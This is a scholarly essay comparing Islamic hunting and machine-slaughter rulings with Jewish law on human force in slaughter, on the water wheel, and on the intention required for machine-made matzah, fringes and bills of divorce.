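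The choice of prey, by contrast, can be left entirely to the dog. If the owner sends it after one animal and it takes another, or takes both, the whole catch is lawful. The Hanafi school has a similar rule. According to the *Fatawa Hindiyya*, a seventeenth-century Indian compilation that ul Haq quotes in Arabic, a hunter who sends a dog or falcon after one animal with a single invocation may eat everything it catches, even several animals, provided it is still on the course he set it. One intention therefore covers every animal caught before the dog or falcon starts acting on its own.

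Finally, if the hunter reaches the prey in time to slaughter it and does not, the meat is unlawful. Sistani excuses him if it dies while he is taking out his knife. If he came without a knife, Sistani does not excuse him, as a precaution, but allows him to let the prey go so that the dog can kill it. Malik, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, seems less willing to allow that. In the *Book of Hunting* of his *Muwatta*, he rejects game that the hunter could have slaughtered while it was in the dog's fangs but left there until it died. Adi once caught game with his dog when he had no knife, and asked whether he could use a flint or a stick. The Prophet told him to make the blood flow with whatever he wished.

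### Where Sunni and Shia rules differ

Sistani accepts a dog that habitually eats from the prey before its owner arrives, but he requires, again as a precaution, that the dog not habitually resist when its owner tries to take the prey. Sunni jurists who follow Adi's reports reject a catch from which the dog has eaten. But Ibn Umar, a companion and the son of the second caliph, said that people could eat a trained dog's catch whether or not the dog had eaten from it, according to HadithWeb's *Muwatta Imam Malik 1037*.

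For Hanafis, eating also decides whether a dog is trained. The reference entry *Hunting*, which relies on the *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, says a dog counts as trained once it has caught game three times without eating it, and a hawk when it comes to its master's call. Talib Notes quotes the Sunni hadith collector Abu Dawud, who likewise saw no harm in a hawk that eats, though he disapproved of a dog that does. These Sunni authorities therefore judge hawks by obedience, much as Sistani judges dogs.

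Sistani holds that a hawk's catch is lawful only if the hunter reaches it alive and slaughters it. The disagreement goes back to the Quran's verse on trained hunting animals, which uses a word derived from the Arabic for "dog". In a report on Thaqalayn, a website of Shia hadith, the sixth Shia imam, Jafar al-Sadiq, says that the verse refers to dogs. He adds that fear had made his father guarded in his rulings on falcons and hawks, but that he himself no longer had to be. Most Sunni scholars read the verse more broadly. An Arabic handbook for hunters, *Tawjīh wa-tanbīh ilā hūāt al-ṣayd wa-muḥibbīh* (2003), extends it to any trained predator, even a lion.

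Opinions on forgetting the invocation do not divide along sectarian lines. In another report, Jafar al-Sadiq treats a hunter who forgets to say God's name like a slaughterer who forgets it. Ul Haq reports that Ahmad ibn Hanbal, founder of the Sunni Hanbali school, excused the slaughterer but not the hunter.

Who sends the dog matters more than who owns it. Malik allowed Muslims to eat game killed by a trained dog belonging to Magians (Zoroastrians, whose own slaughter is not lawful for Muslims), provided that a Muslim sent it. The sender is the one who must be qualified to slaughter, much as if he had borrowed a knife.

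### Naming the arrow or naming the sheep

In slaughter, a man says God's name over a particular animal, while in hunting he says it over the arrow or the dog. The *Hidaya* illustrates the difference with four cases. If a man lays down a sheep, says the name and then slaughters a different sheep, the meat is unlawful. If he changes knives after saying the name but slaughters the same sheep, the meat is lawful. A hunter who says the name, shoots at one animal and hits another may eat what he hit. But if he says the name over one arrow and then shoots a different one, he may not eat what it kills.

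Al-Kasani explained this by what a person can do. Someone with a sheep in front of him can single it out, so the law can make that a condition. A hunter cannot be sure which animal his arrow or dog will reach, so the law could not make singling it out a condition for him. He can still name God over the arrow, because it is in his hand.

Ibn Qudama, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1223, considered and rejected the argument that, since a slaughterer may change knives, a hunter who changes arrows may eat his game. He reasoned that the law stopped requiring the hunter to specify his prey because doing so was too hard, and this reason does not apply to specifying his arrow, which is easy.

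Ul Haq says that jurists' varying phrases have caused confusion here, and that some have held that the name belongs to the knife even in ordinary slaughter. If so, one invocation would cover every animal the knife killed. He thinks the phrases refer to the two kinds of killing, and that in ordinary slaughter the name belongs to the animal.

### The person who sets the blade

The slaughterer must say God's name himself, but neither a dog nor an arrow can do so. Ibn Abidin, a nineteenth-century Hanafi in Damascus quoted in IslamQA's notes, avoided the problem by defining the slaughterer as whoever makes the animal lawful. This definition includes the archer, the person who sends a dog and the person who sets a blade for game to run into.

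The set blade involves the most delegation, because the hunter may be at home when the animal comes and may never have seen it. Early authorities disagreed about the practice. *Musannaf Ibn Abi Shaybah*, a ninth-century collection of early reports and opinions, has a short chapter on sickles that hunters hid, which sometimes cut a limb off a deer or a wild donkey. Ibn Umar said to leave the severed limb and eat the rest. Ata said not to eat the animal. Hasan accepted an animal from a trap with iron in it if the iron had wounded it, and otherwise only if the hunter slaughtered it before it died. Amir disliked the practice, and Salim saw no harm in it.

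The Shia reports on Thaqalayn are stricter about snares. Ali, the first imam, is said to have ruled that a limb cut off by a snare is carrion, and that people may eat only what they reach alive and name God over. But a man who leaves a net in the water and goes home may eat the fish that die in it, because they are the work of his hand. Fish do not need to have their throats cut, which may be why his presence matters much less.

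Ibn Abidin's definition is hard to reconcile with two of the arguments about the slaughter machine. Mahmood held that the force behind the cut must be the slaughterer's own. But when a deer runs onto a hidden sickle, the force comes from the deer, and Ibn Abidin still calls the man who set the sickle the slaughterer, even though he may be asleep. Al-Zarqa's definition makes a person the direct agent only if no other choosing agent acts in between. A dog that picks its own deer looks very much like a choosing agent, which would make the hunter only an indirect cause.

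One could answer that hunting is a special concession and proves nothing about other killing, or that a trained dog does not choose in the relevant sense because it hunts on its owner's behalf. The second answer fits the rest of the rules well, since the catch becomes unlawful when there are signs that the dog was hunting for itself.

So the hunter can let the dog determine which animals die, how many, when, and where it bites them. But he has to start the hunt himself, with a dog that has shown it will obey, and if he finds the prey still alive, he has to slaughter it himself.

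### From the hunt to the factory

If these rules could be applied to a poultry line, they would solve its main difficulty, because one invocation said when sending a dog covers several animals, even if the dog takes a long time to catch them.

Usmani accepts that the rules of voluntary slaughter cannot normally be derived from those of forced slaughter. He tentatively argues for an exception for the invocation alone. His reasons are that the Muslim population is growing, slaughterers seem scarce, and Islamic law has already relaxed the invocation for hunters because of hardship. Ul Haq quotes this argument but omits the doubts Usmani then raises about it, which makes Usmani sound more favourable than he is. Faraz ibn Adam treats the rules for the two kinds of killing as separate.

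The jurists' reasons for the hunting rule count against extending it to factory slaughter. Al-Kasani excused the hunter because he could not single out his prey. A chicken shackled by its legs is almost completely under human control, and only the speed of the chain, which the plant can change, makes it hard to name God over each bird. Ibn Qudama would not extend the concession even from the prey to the arrow, so he is very unlikely to have extended it to a factory.

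Accepting the comparison would also have strange results. If the name belonged to the blade, as it does to the arrow, an operator would need a new invocation after replacing a dull blade but not for a new truckload of chickens. Ibn Abidin's definition helps the machine's supporters more, because it shows that a person can count as the slaughterer without touching the blade or being there when it cuts. But his examples all come from hunting, and the definition assumes that the slaughterer is whoever makes the animal lawful, so it will not persuade somebody who doubts that the operator does this.

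Usmani's main reason for not issuing a ruling was practical, since men with knives had kept up with the chain on Réunion. He had also seen this work at a larger plant near Durban, which killed thousands of chickens a day. The managers of the Canadian plant he visited were willing to try it if local Muslims asked, but the Muslim organisation that certified their meat refused.

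## Jewish slaughter, where human force is needed but intention is not

Islamic scholars disagree about whether the force behind the cut must be the slaughterer's own, as Mahmood holds. In Jewish law this requirement, called *koach gavra* (human force), is settled, though rabbis have argued about where a person's force ends. They also hold that the person need not intend to slaughter anything.

The requirement goes back to a short passage of the Mishnah in Hullin, the tractate on slaughter. If a knife falls and cuts an animal's throat in the standard manner, the meat is forbidden, even though nobody examining the throat afterwards could tell the animal from a kosher one. The reason is a verse in Deuteronomy, "And you shall slaughter…and you shall eat" (Sefaria translation), which the rabbis took to mean that people may eat what they slaughter, but not an animal that was slaughtered "on its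 own". Steinsaltz's *Hullin 31a-b* (2011), a short commentary, explains that the animal must be lying on its side while the knife passes perfectly through its windpipe and gullet.

In the Talmud, which records later discussions of the Mishnah, rabbis infer from the wording that if the meat is forbidden because the knife fell, it is permitted when a person dropped the knife, even if he had no thought of slaughtering. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, traced this view to Rabbi Natan. Natan considered a case in which a man throws a knife to stick it in a wall, and on its way it cuts an animal's throat properly. Natan accepted the slaughter and the Sages rejected it. Oshaya, the young scholar who reported the dispute, added that the law follows Natan.

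Rava had already credited Natan with another ruling, which accepts slaughter by a deaf-mute, a person of unsound mind or a child if others are watching. The Talmud explains why both cases are necessary. The child at least means to cut something, so if we had only his case, we might think the slaughterer must intend to cut. The man throwing the knife has no such intention but is mentally competent, so his case alone might suggest that competence is required. Together, the cases show that the law requires neither an intention to cut nor mental competence.

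They leave open the case of a child who slaughters an animal by throwing a knife at a wall, since he is not competent and does not mean to cut. *Simla Chadasha*, an eighteenth-century code for slaughterers, accepts this slaughter too if someone is watching, because the animal died by human force. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, says that the observers see that the slaughter is done correctly, which makes them more like witnesses than people who lend the child their own intention.

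Jewish law still limits who can perform valid slaughter. The *Shulchan Aruch*, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code, treats a non-Jew's slaughter as invalid even if Jews watch all of it. Meza's *Laws of Kosher Slaughter Shulchan Aruch, Yoreh Deah, Siman 1-27* gives the Hebrew with an English translation. Supervision can make slaughter valid when it is done by a Jewish child who does not understand what he is doing, but not when it is done by an expert butcher who is not Jewish.

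### How much the person must do

If a person need not intend to slaughter, it is hard to distinguish dropping a knife from a knife falling by itself. Steinsaltz explains that medieval commentators disagreed about this. The Rashba, a Spanish rabbi, suggested that letting a knife slip from one's hand is still the act of an intelligent person. He compared it to the law of damages, under which a man who stands up with a forgotten stone in his lap must pay for whatever it breaks. On this reading, the falling knife that the Mishnah forbids is one that the wind blew down.

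The Meiri, in Provence, replied that a person can owe damages merely for causing a loss, but slaughter requires his direct force, so he must make the knife fall. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, also required that he intend the knife to fall, though not that he intend to slaughter, because otherwise the wind might as well have blown it off a table.

The most detailed modern discussion is Shaul Yonatan Weingort's Hebrew article *Slaughter and Circumcision with Laser Beams* (2001–02). He reports that the Rashba argued for leniency but ruled strictly in the end. He also reads the Rosh, a German-born authority who died in 1327, as setting a minimum like Rashi's. The Rosh reasoned that "you shall slaughter" must mean at least as much as "you shall do", and that someone who moves without intending anything has not done anything.

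Karo required force but not this minimal intention. If a person knocks a knife down with his hand or foot, without any intention, and it slaughters the animal properly, the meat is kosher. If the knife was resting in his hand or lap and slipped out, the meat is forbidden, as if the knife had fallen by itself. The rulings differ because his hand or foot pushes the knife in the first case, while only the knife's weight moves it in the second. Meza's English translation has "with intention" in the first ruling, which reverses the Hebrew.

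*Simla Chadasha* applies this test with great precision:

- If a thrown knife hits a wall, bounces back and cuts an animal, the slaughter is valid, because the force is still that of the throw.
- If someone throws a knife upwards and it cuts an animal while travelling sideways, the slaughter is valid. If it goes straight up and cuts the animal as it drops back, the slaughter is invalid.
- If someone throws a stone that strikes a knife, and the knife then slaughters, the meat is forbidden out of doubt. The knife moved by "the force of his force", which may not count as his own.
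- If someone holds a knife above an animal and opens his hand so that it will fall and slaughter, the slaughter is invalid. He has stopped holding the knife up, but he has not moved it.

If a man deliberately opens his hand so that a knife falls and slaughters an animal, nobody may eat the meat, because human force did not drive the knife. But the meat is kosher if he throws the knife at a wall and it slaughters an animal on the way, even though he didn't intend to slaughter it. This makes it very hard to treat human force as merely a sign of intention, since each can be present without the other.

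The code, however, sides with the stricter authorities on the minimum and rejects the slaughter if a hand bumps the knife by accident. Its modern annotators note that Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of the Chabad movement, saw no need for this strictness. The rule about gravity has also had opponents. According to Weingort, the Tosafot, medieval glosses on the Talmud, treat the wind as a person's own force under the accepted view of liability for fire. On that view, the slaughter would be valid if someone set a knife on a ledge intending the wind to blow it down.

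### The water wheel, turn by turn

The Talmud contains a case much closer to a machine. One early teaching accepts slaughter by a man using a knife attached to a wheel, and another rejects it. Hadran's *Chullin 16*, a page of Talmud with translation, gives two ways of reconciling them. Perhaps the accepted wheel is a potter's wheel, which a person drives, and the rejected one is a water wheel. Or perhaps both are water wheels, and the ruling depends on whether the cut came from "first force" or "second force".

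Dafyomi.co.il defines first force as the initial surge of water that starts the wheel when the slaughterer removes the barrier. Second force is the flow that follows. The distinction also applied to murder. Rav Pappa, another Babylonian rabbi, discussed a man who ties somebody up and diverts water onto him. If the first surge drowns the victim, the man is liable, because the water counts as "his arrows". If the victim drowns only in the later flow, the man caused the death indirectly and is exempt.

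Maimonides held that a water wheel's first turn after a person releases the water comes from human power, but later turns come from the power of the water. Karo adopted this rule and added a distinction, as TorahJudaism's *Yoreh Deah Siman 7 Seif 1* shows. People may plan to slaughter with a wheel they turn by hand or foot. They should not plan to slaughter with a water wheel, but they may eat the meat if the wheel's first turn slaughtered the animal.

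Suppose a knife is fixed to the rim of a water wheel that turns once every five seconds, and someone holds a new chicken in its path on each turn. A slaughterer lifts the sluice gate, lets the wheel turn twelve times and lowers the gate. Even if every cut is perfect, only the first chicken is kosher after the fact. The other eleven are not, although the same lifting of the gate drove the wheel for all of them and the second was cut only five seconds after the first. If the first chicken had met the knife on the wheel's second turn, none would be kosher.

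He could make all twelve slaughters valid by lowering the gate after each turn, waiting for the wheel to stop and lifting it again, though Karo would not let him plan to do this. That restriction would not apply if he turned the wheel by hand. Each lift of the gate therefore counts for only one turn, whatever he was thinking when he lifted it. Islamic jurists who accept the slaughter machine ask how many birds one invocation covers. The rabbis similarly ask how much one act of human force covers, and a better or longer-lasting intention would not change their answer.

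The boundary is less exact than Maimonides makes it seem. Weingort quotes Rashi, who describes first force as the water turning the wheel "a first and second time", which would seem to make the second chicken's slaughter valid too. Weingort also points out that counting turns doesn't account for the size of the wheel. Avraham Shapiro, a Lithuanian rabbi writing about electric pumps for ritual baths, instead defined first force as the amount of water that would get through if the person opened the gate and immediately closed it. That much water might not turn a heavy wheel far enough to reach even the first chicken.

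It is also odd that releasing water counts as human force when releasing a knife does not. In both cases the person removes what was holding something back, and gravity then moves it. The wording of *Simla Chadasha* suggests a possible answer, that the man who opens his hand only withdraws his strength, while the man at the sluice must exert himself to lift the gate. But the strength he uses on the gate does not turn the wheel, and Mahmood would probably say that both men only removed an obstacle. The comparison with the drowned man seems to support the water rule better, since it would be strange to say that someone who releases a flood onto a bound victim has not killed him.

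### A blade that runs on electricity

Weingort judges electric motors by analogy with the water wheel. When a button starts the machine, the first turn of the blade may count as first force, but later turns certainly come from second force. He would not allow anyone to rely even on the first turn. Some authorities explain the restriction on water wheels as a precaution, in case people who saw the first turn accepted went on to use the second. Weingort thinks this precaution applies even more to an electric machine, where it is unclear when the first turn ends.

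A rotary blade on a poultry line spins much faster than the birds arrive, so its first turn would normally be over before any throat reached it. Under the Jewish rule, probably none of the 16,800 birds in the two-hour Islamic example would be acceptable.

One might reply that the water is already behind the gate, whereas pressing the button creates the current, as Rasheed Ahmed argued in defence of the slaughter machine. According to Weingort, Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading twentieth-century authority in Jerusalem, considered this point and refused to distinguish an electric current from one of water or wind.

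Weingort takes a different view of a machine that runs only while someone holds down the button. He argues that it works by the person's force at every stage, so there is no second force to guard against. One could object that the person is merely preventing the machine from stopping, but Weingort answers that the person is feeding energy into it.

This answer is not fully convincing. A finger on a switch supplies none of the energy that drives the blade, whether it presses once or stays down. A man who held a spring-loaded sluice gate open would also be keeping the water running, and nothing in Maimonides' rule suggests that this would make the second turn his. The held button provides continuous control. Siraj Desai gave control as his reason for allowing a similar machine, though he required a separate press for each chicken. Weingort's argument has no such limit, so a slaughterer could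 apparently kill a hundred animals in one run by keeping his finger down.

Laser slaughter, Weingort's subject, does well on the test of force because the cut lasts a fraction of a second, so all of it is first force. He sees clear advantages, including that fewer slaughterers could kill more animals and nobody would have to check a knife for nicks. He still forbids it, because a laser burns through the throat and slaughter has to cut. Any motorised blade would face similar rules about the cut itself. For example, the cut is invalid if the knife pauses partway or presses down without being drawn across the throat.

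### When the purpose matters

Slaughtering an offering in the Temple, unlike ordinary slaughter, required intention. Leviticus says that the person bringing the offering "shall slaughter the bull", and the rabbis took this to mean that he must intend to slaughter that bull. *Simla Chadasha* explains that they then inferred that ordinary slaughter has no such requirement, since otherwise the Torah would not have needed to state it for offerings. *Shehitat Hulin ve-Kodashim*, a Hebrew essay on ordinary and consecrated slaughter, suggests that both kinds keep the meat from being forbidden as carrion, and that slaughtering an offering is also an act of worship. The extra intention would then be required for the worship.

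The rabbis disputed how far the exemption extends beyond slaughter. One case in the Talmud is a woman who was forced into a ritual bath after menstruating. Rav held that she may return to her husband but may not eat the food set aside for priestly families. Rabbi Yohanan held that she may do neither. Rav Nahman defended Rav by saying that ordinary matters need no intention, and cited a ruling that a wave breaking over a person purifies him just as it purifies pots. The Talmud replies that the person may have been sitting waiting for the wave.

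Weingort gives two explanations of why slaughter needs no religious intention, even for those who think commandments generally do. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, said that intention is needed only when the act is itself an obligation, whereas slaughter makes it permissible to eat meat. Akiva Eger, writing some six centuries later, treated slaughter as a restriction on eating meat, since an animal has to be slaughtered only if someone is going to eat it. Neither explanation covers baking matzah for the Passover commandment. Some authorities require the baking to be done with that purpose in mind, so using a machine raises a problem for matzah that it does not raise for slaughter.

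A bad purpose can still invalidate an ordinary slaughter. Karo rejects the meat if the slaughterer acts for the sake of a mountain or a river, even if he only hopes for a cure and does not mean to worship it. He also rejects it if the slaughterer declares the animal to be a kind of offering that people can vow to bring, because slaughtering such an offering outside the Temple is forbidden. But a Jew who slaughters a non-Jew's animal need not worry about the owner's intention.

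Solomon Luria, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi, went further and ruled that slaughter with a thrown knife is invalid if the thrower was trying to kill the animal in a non-kosher way. He reasoned that slaughter does require a purpose, but because animals are normally meant for slaughter, someone with no particular purpose counts as having intended it. Weingort notes that several later authorities disagreed, and the rulings on children and thrown knives are easier to explain if those authorities were right.

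In *Yesod Din Shechita*, a Hebrew essay on the basis of the law of slaughter, Yoav Shacham asks whether slaughter is only a technical means of keeping an animal from becoming carrion, or a human act with its own legal meaning. If it were only a technical means, it would be hard to explain why a perfect cut by a falling knife is invalid. If it is a human act, it requires unusually little intention, because a person can perform it while aiming the knife at a wall. The cut must come from a person, but what he intends hardly matters unless he has one of the forbidden purposes.

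## Machine-made matzah and other objects made for a religious purpose

A Jewish child who does not understand what he is doing can validly slaughter a chicken if someone watches him, but he cannot knead the dough for matzah, the unleavened bread that Jews must eat at the seder, the ritual meal that opens Passover. A verse in Exodus tells the Israelites to "guard" the matzot, and the Talmud takes this to mean guarding them for the sake of the commandment. *Machine Matzot* (Manning 2018) collects the sources, including one about loaves baked without leaven for a Temple offering. Eating these loaves at the seder does not fulfill the obligation, because whoever guarded the dough did so for the sake of the offering. Rashi read the verse as requiring people to guard the dough with the commandment in mind. Karo's code therefore excludes a non-Jew, a deaf-mute, a person of unsound mind and a child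 from making the dough.

The rule applies to the matzah eaten at the seder to fulfil the commandment. During the rest of Passover, Jews must avoid leaven but need not eat matzah.

### The dispute of 1859

In 1838 an Alsatian Jew named Isaac Singer built the first known machine for rolling matzah dough. Sarna points out in *How Matzah Became Square* that it did not knead. Various rabbis approved the machine, and it spread through France, Germany, England and Hungary. The fight began when machines reached Galicia, the Austrian part of Poland. In 1859 Shlomo Kluger, the rabbi of Brody, and other opponents published their rulings as an "Announcement to the House of Israel". Yosef Shaul Nathanson, the rabbi of Lemberg (now Lviv), replied the same year with an "Annulment of the Announcement", and complained that most of the opponents had never seen the machines. One opponent was his brother-in-law,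 Mordechai Zev Ettinger. According to Hoffman in *1856 and the War of the Matzos*, the quarrel ended their 25 years of writing together.

Much of the argument was about leavening. Dough has to be out of the oven within 18 minutes, and Kluger feared that crumbs would stick in the machine, that the machine would warm the dough, and that nobody would feel for stray wheat kernels by hand. Some machines cut the matzah round, and bakers put the trimmings into the next batch. Nathanson answered that the machine was fast and that its large parts were easier to clean than hand tools. Bakers avoided trimmings by making matzah square. Hand baking had problems too, and the rabbinical court in Krakow reported that workers had been eating bread sandwiches over the dough. Avraham Sofer, the rabbi of Pressburg (now Bratislava), stood in a bakery with his court for many hours before he approved a machine.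 Inspection could settle these questions, and Manning reports agreement that modern machines no longer raise them.

Kluger also worried about the bakers. Poor people earned their Passover money in the matzah bakeries, and a hand bakery employed about twice as many workers as one with a machine, according to The Jewish Press (2024). Nathanson's side replied that nobody had shown the same concern for scribes when printing replaced them, as My Jewish Learning's *The Matzah-Baking Machine* recounts, and that cheaper matzah would help far more of the poor. This dispute concerns what a community owes its workers, and it would have been much the same if the machine had made shoes. It doesn't affect whether the matzah is valid.

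Kluger's remaining objection was that a machine cannot intend anything. Nathanson's supporters replied that an adult had to start the machine and that it was a tool like a rolling pin, so the purpose of the Jew who worked it was enough. They could add that people still kneaded and baked the dough and turned the rollers by hand.

Electricity removed the last part of this defence. Shalom Mordechai Schwadron, a Galician authority known as the Maharsham, at first permitted machine matzah because workers had to keep turning the machinery. Hoffman says the Maharsham withdrew his permission once electricity supplied the power, although Manning notes that the Maharsham's descendants still argue about his final view. In America, the Manischewitz company introduced a machine in 1920 that could make 1.25 million matzot a day. It advertised that "no human hand touches these matsas in their manufacture".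 The slogan was meant to reassure customers about hygiene, but it comes close to Kluger's complaint.

### Four ways to give machine matzah a purpose

Later authorities had to explain how matzah made mostly by a motor could count as made for the sake of the commandment. Einstadter's *Making Machine-Matzah Lishma* sets out four explanations.

Avraham Teomim relied on the wording of the verse. He argued that the Torah uses the verb "to make" when it requires a person to perform an act himself, but about matzah it uses only "guard". He concluded that an overseer can designate the matzah for the commandment while the machine does the work, provided that adult Jews are running it. The same reasoning, though, seems to let an adult stand beside a child who is kneading and supply the purpose for him. The Rosh accepted that arrangement, but the Rashba rejected it and most later authorities followed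 the Rashba. Teomim's argument is therefore incomplete without some reason why an overseer's purpose is enough for a machine but not for a child.

Avraham Yeshayah Karelitz, a twentieth-century authority known as the Hazon Ish, addressed an apparent contradiction in the Rosh's rulings. The Rosh held that a supervised child can take part in the ceremony that releases a childless widow from marrying her husband's brother, because removing a shoe takes only a moment. Such a child cannot write a bill of divorce, because he could not keep its purpose in mind for so long. Yet the Rosh let a supervised child make matzah, which also takes a while. The Hazon Ish concluded that a person making matzah must have its purpose in mind only at the start, and that the rest of the work is presumed to be done for the same purpose. Some groups in Israel now mix the flour and water by hand for the sake of the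 commandment and let a machine do the rest.

Since the child's mind will have wandered, this presumption cannot be about what he is thinking. It must attach to the process, which helps the machine. But Ovadiah Yosef, a leading Sephardi authority in Israel, denied that the purpose lasts that long on an automatic line. He held that if the operator says "for the sake of the commandment" as he presses the button, his words apply only to the machine's first force, and what the machine does afterwards has no purpose behind it. He allowed people to rely on machine matzah at the seder only when they cannot get suitable handmade matzah. The *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard commentary on Karo's code, is demanding about duration too. Even those who accept a supervised non-Jew, it says, expect the supervisor to keep reminding him of the purpose, and one reminder at the beginning is not enough. (The Hazon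 Ish was no champion of machine matzah himself. Manning reports that when he saw his brother-in-law's children eating it, he told their father that it was leaven.)

Refael of Volozhin argued from the Sabbath laws that whoever puts the ingredients into the matzah machine has done the baking, and that his purpose covers all of it. Someone who pours grain into a mill on the Sabbath has fully violated the ban on grinding, even if wind or water turns the stones, because that is how people normally grind. His questioner objected that the Sabbath is special, since the Torah specifically forbids purposeful work that day. Refael thought that the law of damages was the exception and that everything else followed the Sabbath rule.

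The water wheel is a serious difficulty for him. Slaughter is not a matter of damages, yet it is attributed to the person who releases the water only on the wheel's first turn. He could answer that mills are the normal way to grind, whereas nobody normally slaughters with a water wheel. But then the status of machine matzah would depend on how common the machines were, and matzah that was invalid in 1838 might have become valid by 1938 even if it was made the same way.

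Malkiel Tenenbaum, in his responsa *Divrei Malkiel*, pointed out that the Torah says to guard the dough, which means keeping it from rising, but never says to knead or bake for the sake of the commandment. On his view, people who watch the machine to keep the dough from rising perform the required act themselves, and the machine can do the kneading. The Hungarian authority Moses Sofer had already asked why, on this reasoning, a child could not knead while adults kept watch. He answered that a guard has to be in control, and dough begins to rise as soon as the kneading stops, before the adult can prevent it. Einstadter suggests that people watching a machine are better placed to step in.

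The harder objection comes from Rashi, who explained elsewhere that guarding the matzah means kneading it for its purpose, because kneading stops the dough from rising. Shneur Zalman of Liadi cited this in his code as a reason why watching is not enough. If Rashi is right, the machine does the guarding and the people only watch. Maimonides' reading avoids these difficulties because he took the verse to require extra care against leaven and did not mention intention. The American rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik observed that on this view machine matzah is certainly valid for the seder.

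### Tzvi Pesach Frank on tools without minds

Opponents compared the machine to a child. They argued that the law excludes children because they lack understanding, so it must also exclude a machine, which has no more understanding than a child. Tzvi Pesach Frank, a twentieth-century rabbi in Jerusalem, used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion.

He began with the Rashba's ruling that an adult Jew cannot solve the problem by standing over a child or a non-Jew and telling him to knead for the sake of the commandment. Frank, like Joseph Babad before him, explained why the adult's purpose and constant presence are not enough by the principle that a person does not control what is in somebody else's hand. As Peninei Halakha's *The Fitness of Handmade and Machine-Made Matza for the Mitzva* summarises the argument, children and non-Jews have intelligence of their own, so a supervisor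 cannot supply the intention for their work. A machine has no intelligence that could displace the operator's purpose, so his purpose is effective. On this argument, machine matzah is acceptable even for those who follow the Rashba.

Frank's argument gives Teomim the distinction he needed and explains how having no mind can be better than having a child's. But it doesn't show that the kneading is the operator's act. A river has no mind either, yet the wheel's second turn doesn't count as the slaughterer's act. Frank therefore also has to say that making matzah does not require human force, as Nathanson's supporters had said in 1859. Brody's *Is there a between hand-made and machine-made matza?* describes them as holding that the rule requires awareness of the commandment but not physical involvement.

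One can also explain the Rashba's position without mentioning minds. Ben Zion Abba Shaul, a Jerusalem authority, suggested that every intention must accompany an action. An electric machine may perform a great many actions, and the operator's intention accompanies very few of them. If that is the Rashba's reason, a machine is no better than a child. Hoffman replies that nobody can see the electrons, so it makes sense to attribute the work to whoever pulls the switch. This reply seems weak, since the machine's separate movements are visible.

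Suppose a bakery installs software that decides how long to knead each batch, how hot to run the oven and which dough to throw away. Whether Frank's argument still works depends on which trait of the child kept the supervisor's purpose from counting.

If the child's intelligence kept anyone else from supplying the purpose, a clever enough machine would do the same. Rabbis who deny machines any real understanding have not ruled this out. Yosef Zvi Rimon, the rabbinic head of the Jerusalem College of Technology, said in Jewish Action's *The Next Frontier in Jewish Law* that even a robot with intellect would lack *da'at*, the understanding that such commandments require, and so could not write a Torah scroll. But under Jewish law, the child lacks *da'at* too. Frank's argument works only if a mind can be too limited to supply the purpose but developed enough to keep anyone else from supplying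 it. Rimon's robot, with intellect but no *da'at*, seems to fit this description. It could not make matzah for the sake of the commandment, and perhaps nobody could do so through it.

If what mattered was control, the bakery's matzah is easier to permit. Einstadter notes that the principle concerns things in another human being's hand, and that people run machines. Software that picks a kneading time within the baker's limits does not take the dough out of his control the way a stubborn child would. In a 2019 responsum excerpted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025), the Conservative rabbi Daniel Nevins wrote that machines complete the tasks people give them and cannot set independent goals or refuse orders. He was describing programs that mostly follow predetermined rules. Chatbots now refuse requests every day, though a refusal may only reflect limits the developer set.

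Rabbis have disagreed about whether people can make something with a mind. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, reviews their discussions of an artificial man that Rava is said to have created. In the story, the man could go on an errand but could not answer a question. Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century German rabbi, thought that the man merely followed gestures, like a trained dog. Gershon Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, held that a perfectly righteous person could create a complete human being. If Emden was right, an artificial helper would be more intelligent than the machine but less intelligent than the child, and Frank's argument does not cover that case.

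Eliezer Melamed, who wrote *Peninei Halakha*, says people used to do more to keep the machinery going. Modern machines run at the touch of a button, so he sees more reason to fear that nobody has done any specific act for the sake of the commandment. On Frank's view this should make no difference, because a fully automatic conveyor belt is as mindless as a hand crank. It matters to Melamed because an automatic line involves fewer human actions that an intention could attach to. He still accepts the consensus that the operator's or supervisor's intention is enough. He recommends handmade matzah only for the small portions that fulfil the commandment, because he thinks it better for the purpose to be present throughout the work.

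### Fringes

The Torah also tells Jews to put fringes, called *tzitzit*, on the corners of four-cornered garments. The threads must be spun for that purpose. Under Karo's code, either the spinner says at the start that the thread is for tzitzit, or someone tells a woman, "spin me fringes for a shawl." An instruction can therefore supply the purpose when the recipient is a competent Jewish adult. If a non-Jew spins while a Jew stands over him and tells him what the thread is for, Maimonides rejects the thread but the Rosh accepts it.

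Rulings on machine-spun threads depend on whether the spinning requires human force and how long the religious purpose must last, as Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Tallit's Corners* shows. The responsa *Minchat Yitzchak* require human force and a purpose that lasts throughout the spinning, so they allow only handmade threads. Abraham Isaac Kook, the Hazon Ish and Frank required no human force, and required the purpose only at the start, so they accepted machine-made threads if the person who started the machine had the commandment in mind.

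Frank defended this by extending Teomim's point about the verb but, as another authority objected, the Torah does say that the Israelites shall "make" fringes. One could reply that the verse is about making the fringe, not spinning the thread, though the rule about purpose comes from a verse with the same verb.

In practice the lenient side has largely won. Hasidic leaders were the fiercest opponents of machine matzah, but at the end of the First World War the head of the Chabad movement had fringes made by machine for Jewish refugees and allowed the refugees to say the blessing, according to the website Daat.

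Even for handwork, it is unclear how long a purpose lasts. Mann (2025) answered a question about someone who was told to make fringes for the sake of the commandment and made them later, at home. He thought the formal effect of the instruction might well have lapsed with the change of time and place. But he considered the case for the fringes' validity very strong, because the maker probably still had the purpose in mind. This reasoning could not apply to a machine, because a machine has no purpose in mind once the formal effect of the operator's words has lapsed.

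### Scrolls and the bill of divorce

Some religious texts must be both made and written for a purpose. They include Torah scrolls, the parchments in *tefillin* (small leather boxes worn at prayer) and *mezuzot* (cases fixed to doorposts), and the *get*, the document by which a Jewish husband divorces his wife.

The purpose behind a get, or bill of divorce, has to be unusually specific. The Mishnah describes a man who hears scribes in a market reading out a get in which the names match his and his wife's. He cannot use it, because the scribe did not write it for her. A scribe may prepare the standard wording in advance, but he has to leave blanks for the names and the date. Moses Sofer was inclined to say that the purpose is needed only when the scribe begins to write, as with matzah, but this is hard to reconcile with the Rosh's reason for excluding the child.

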